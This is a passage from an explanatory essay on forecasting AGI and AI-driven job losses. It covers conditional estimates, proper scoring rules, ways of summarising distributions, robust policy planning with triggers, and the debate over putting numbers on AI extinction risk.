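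Emil knows in advance how far the result should move his estimate: to 80% if AI passes and to 30% if it fails. He gives AI a 60% chance of passing, so the average of his possible future estimates is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches his current estimate. The two always match when a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, so a forecaster who expects to raise their estimate over the next two years should already have raised it.

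### The half about jobs

Emil can't fix "all jobs are gone" by replacing "all" with a single percentage. He has three scenarios in mind for 2036, and the last two differ in whether AI does more than half of all paid work by then.

| Scenario for 2036 | Chance | Change in employment since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 40% | +2% |
| AGI, slow adoption | 40% | −5% |
| AGI, fast adoption | 20% | −40% |
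| Average | | −9% |

None of the scenarios includes a 9% fall. A government that prepared for one would be preparing for a bad recession. It would probably do too much, with a one-in-five chance of doing far too little. The economists' separate forecasts of labour force participation under slow and rapid AI progress were much more useful to readers than their overall median.

Averages across occupations and countries hide just as much. Suppose that in each of two countries with 1,000 workers, AI removes 60% of clerical jobs, care work grows by 20% and nothing else changes.

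| | Clerks | Care workers | Others | Total after the change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 → 40 | 200 → 240 | 700 → 700 | 980 | −2% |
| Country B | 300 → 120 | 100 → 120 | 600 → 600 | 840 | −16% |

Total employment barely changes in Country A, even though most of its clerks have lost their jobs. Country B loses eight times as many jobs only because more of its people were clerks. A forecast for the whole world would average the two countries, so neither government could use it.

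The choice of measure can hide a loss as well. If clerks keep their jobs but work half the hours, employment doesn't change while their income may halve. Unemployment can stay flat while people leave the labour force, as those same economists expected. Emil therefore has to name a country, an occupation if he means one, and a measure. His full forecast now reads like this:

> This forecast was made on 30 November 2026. AGI here means AI that a majority of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agrees meets the institute's conditions. The chance that AGI exists is 15% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 60% by the end of 2036, which leaves 40% for later or never. The 2036 estimate is 70% if nobody halts large training runs for a year or more, and 20% if somebody does. It will rise to 80% if AI can reliably finish multiweek software projects by the end of 2028, and fall to 30%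 if it can't. In 2036, the number of people in paid work in the United States will probably be between 4% lower and 8% higher than today without AGI (a 40% chance), between 12% lower and 2% higher with AGI and slow adoption (40%), and between 15% and 70% lower with AGI and fast adoption (20%). Each range has an 80% chance of containing the result if its scenario occurs. Clerical work will shrink most in all three scenarios. The chance that fewer than one in ten working-age adults has a paid job is about 1%.

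This version is much longer than the original eleven words and too long for a headline. If Emil gets only one sentence, he could say that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2036 and that there is a 20% chance of very large job losses by then. That sentence leaves out the definition and the conditions, but it includes both the likely outcome and the dangerous one.

### How to score a date and a distribution

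If Emil's reputation will depend on his forecast, the scoring method should reward him for saying what he believes. A *proper scoring rule* does this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. Suppose Emil believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and he scores (1 − *p*)², and otherwise he scores *p*². His expected score is

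*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better, and he can't change the last term, so he should state *p* = *q*. Rounding matters little under this formula, since saying 60% when he believes 62% makes his expected score only 0.0004 worse.

Scoring a forecaster on the plain gap between his stated probability and the outcome, instead of the squared gap, would reward exaggeration. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If he thinks the event is 60% likely and says so, his expected gap is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If he claims to be 100% sure, it falls to 0.40. The public probably judges pundits roughly this way, which may be one reason so many of them name a year for AGI.

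Now compare Emil with Dora, who is almost certain that AGI will arrive in 2033. They divide their belief among four periods:

| | 2027–2032 | 2033 | 2034–2036 | After 2036, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 2% | 94% | 2% | 2% |
| Emil | 43% | 7% | 10% | 40% |

With several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds the squared gaps for all of them, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

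| When AGI arrives | Dora, Brier | Emil, Brier | Dora, log | Emil, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 3.91 | 0.84 |
| 2033 | 0.005 | 1.22 | 0.06 | 2.66 |
| 2034–2036 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| After 2036, or never | 1.84 | 0.56 | 3.91 | 0.92 |

If AGI arrives in 2033, Dora wins easily, and she deserves to if she had good evidence. Otherwise, Emil wins. Over many forecasts like these, if the misses are spread as Emil expects, Dora would have to pick the exact year about half the time to match him. Nothing in the record of long-range forecasting suggests that people can do this.

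These scores are harsh on Dora if AGI arrives in early 2034, because they don't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. A fairer method is to score each forecaster on whether AGI has arrived by the end of each year from 2027 to 2036, then average the ten Brier scores. If AGI arrives in 2034, Dora scores about 0.09, which is better than the roughly 0.13 for Emil's more cautious forecast. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, she scores 0.38 and he scores 0.17.

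Nobody can complete these tables until AGI arrives or 2036 ends. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one attempt to avoid the wait, called *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In some tests, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they put in more effort. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict others' forecasts is to start from the last published median, so the group may agree more even though nobody has learned anything new.

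We also learn very little from scoring forecasts of rare events, such as Emil's 1% chance that paid work nearly disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better, we would need to score around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, or a trillion with the Brier score.

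The opposite mistake is easy to catch with the logarithmic rule, since anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. They should report the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top. But they should also act on that number, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted anything. However, nobody can check whether 1% should have had half the weight.

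### Quantiles, words and stories

Most readers will never see a full distribution, so forecasters have to summarize it. Quoting two percentiles is probably the best way. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski recommends saying that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also report how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

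On its own, "20% by 2048" suggests a group of people who all think early automation is unlikely, when some of them had almost ruled it out and others expected it. His shortest version, that experts think automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, omits this disagreement and the 40% chance that the date lies outside that range.

A forecast that gives only a few percentiles also leaves other people to fill in the rest of the curve. The curves that earlier analysts fitted to the survey answers sometimes didn't match those answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of automation within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. If the extremes matter, it is better to ask forecasters about them directly.

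Words are easier to read than percentiles, but people use the same word for very different chances. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, therefore gives each term a fixed range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. On this scale Emil would call AGI by 2036 "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66%.

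Such a scale saves readers from guessing what a word means, but it makes forecasts less precise. Emil could halve his forecast, from 66% to 33%, without changing the word. If a forecaster calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, their Brier score could be anything from 0.44 to 1. The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale, where "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1% and so covers both a one-in-a-hundred disaster and a one-in-a-billion one.

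The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Ten-year AI forecasts could include a similar rating. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that a fair coin and a process we know nothing about both get 50%, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. He thinks people who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. Readers of a printed forecast usually can't, so the forecaster should include that information with the number.

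Scenarios describe possible futures without saying how likely each one is. The OECD and the International AI Safety Report 2026 both use them to show several paths that AI progress might take up to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration. This lets governments that disagree about the odds discuss the same futures, and it stops them from ignoring a possibility because someone gave it only a 10% chance. But readers can't tell how likely the acceleration is, and they may treat the middle path as the official forecast.

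A scenario with numbers and dates can still be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they provisionally raised that to about 75%. If the pace stayed at 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The grade depends on how they combine the predictions. Counting each one equally, instead of grouping them by type, gave an average of 75% and a median of 84% in February. The grades measure only speed, so they can't show how likely the scenario was in the first place.

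Conditional forecasts can show why people disagree. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ mainly over how well benchmark results measure progress towards AGI. If each of them gave the chance that AI will reach a certain benchmark score by 2030, and then the chance of AGI by 2036 given that score, readers could see the disagreement in the second number. This approach requires more questions, and many will never be scored because their conditions aren't met.

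### Plans that work for many probabilities

A government may not need an exact probability. Suppose it has three options for helping people who lose work to AI and faces two possible futures. The cost figures, which include the harm to workers, are invented for illustration.

| Option | Cost if job losses are small | Cost if job losses are large |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 0 | 100 |
| Build a scheme that can expand quickly | 10 | 40 |
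| Run a full programme now | 40 | 30 |

If the chance of large losses is *p*, the expected cost is 100*p* for doing nothing, 10 + 30*p* for the scheme that can expand, and 40 − 10*p* for the full programme. Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is below about 14%, the full programme is cheapest when it is above 75%, and the scheme that can expand is cheapest in between. An official who believes *p* is 20% and another who believes it is 70% can therefore agree on the scheme that can expand.

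Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning, which aims for a result that is acceptable in many futures. They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack they think unlikely if it would do enough damage. The method gives up the best result in any single future, since the expanding scheme is never the cheapest option in hindsight. It also still depends on probabilities. Somebody who puts the chance of large job losses at 5% should do nothing yet, so the officials have to agree that the chance is higher than that.

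An adaptable plan needs a rule for when to change it. Sarma and colleagues want governments to name observable triggers in advance, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments would have to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

Both triggers may be closer than they sound. Recent models already complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and task length has been doubling every few months. On the second trigger, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's measured research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An equal gain over the next six months would bring the share above 50%.

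But the week-long tasks are tidy test problems that models complete about half the time, and researchers still set Claude's tasks and supervise the work. Whether either trigger has been reached depends on what "completes" and "substantially automates" mean, so triggers need written tests as much as forecasts do. The second trigger also relies on companies measuring themselves and publishing the result, which Sarma and colleagues think a company may be reluctant to do alone.

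Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to its own kind of evidence. Safety rules would depend on what AI can do, while help for workers would depend on job losses and changes in productivity. This avoids spending money on a problem that never appears. But help for workers would then start after people have lost their jobs, and retraining takes years. An earlier trigger, such as a sharp fall in hiring, would give more warning but also more false alarms.

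### Should forecasters give numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction do more harm than good when governments use them to justify policy. They don't object to private or academic forecasting, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.

In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Car insurers have records of thousands of similar drivers, and asteroid researchers have physics and thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no accepted theory, and nobody can tell from past scores who is good at estimating tiny risks. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, but a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by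 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Their strongest argument is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. When a number has no argument behind it, they write, experts turn vague fears into exact-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Alexander replies that refusing to give a number doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. An expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency would act differently in the two cases. The expert is guessing whether they use a word or a number, but a vague word can't be scored for accuracy. Alexander adds that good forecasters' exact figures are informative. When superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. But that evidence comes from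 questions whose outcomes could be checked, and there is no comparable record for ten-year AI forecasts.

People can interpret the same probability in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. But stating a number also exposed a disagreement. If Khan had said only that the risk was low, the experts who found her figure bewildering would have agreed with her without noticing that their views differed.

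Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast in words when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They promise to argue the point elsewhere, but the claim is still a judgement about probability, and it would be easier to examine if they gave a number.

Numerical forecasts suit AGI dates better than they suit extinction. Forecasters who use a written definition of AGI can be proved wrong, and a 60% chance is far from the tiny probabilities that scoring can't check. But like an extinction forecast, an AGI forecast for 2036 has no close precedent, and no one has a record of getting such forecasts right. Emil's number is therefore worth publishing, but it doesn't justify an expensive policy unless he can explain how he reached it.

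A forecast can be wrong in either direction, so its uncertainty is not a reason to expect nothing unusual. Some people reason that since no model is certain to be right, they can go on believing that AGI is far away and that all will be well. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in his review of Biological Anchors. The date in Cotra's 2020 report was uncertain, and it now looks about twenty years too late. Readers who dismissed it and assumed that AGI was even further off would have made a larger mistake.

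Doubting a forecast spreads the probability over earlier years as well as later ones. Dora is nearly sure that AGI will arrive in 2033 and gives it at most a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Emil is much less sure of that date, so he gives it 15%.

Uncertainty doesn't make every alarming story likely, either. Emil still puts the near-disappearance of paid work at 1%, because many separate things would have to happen first. With the invented costs above, a minister who distrusts his 20% chance of very large job losses only has to decide whether the true figure lies between 14% and 75%.
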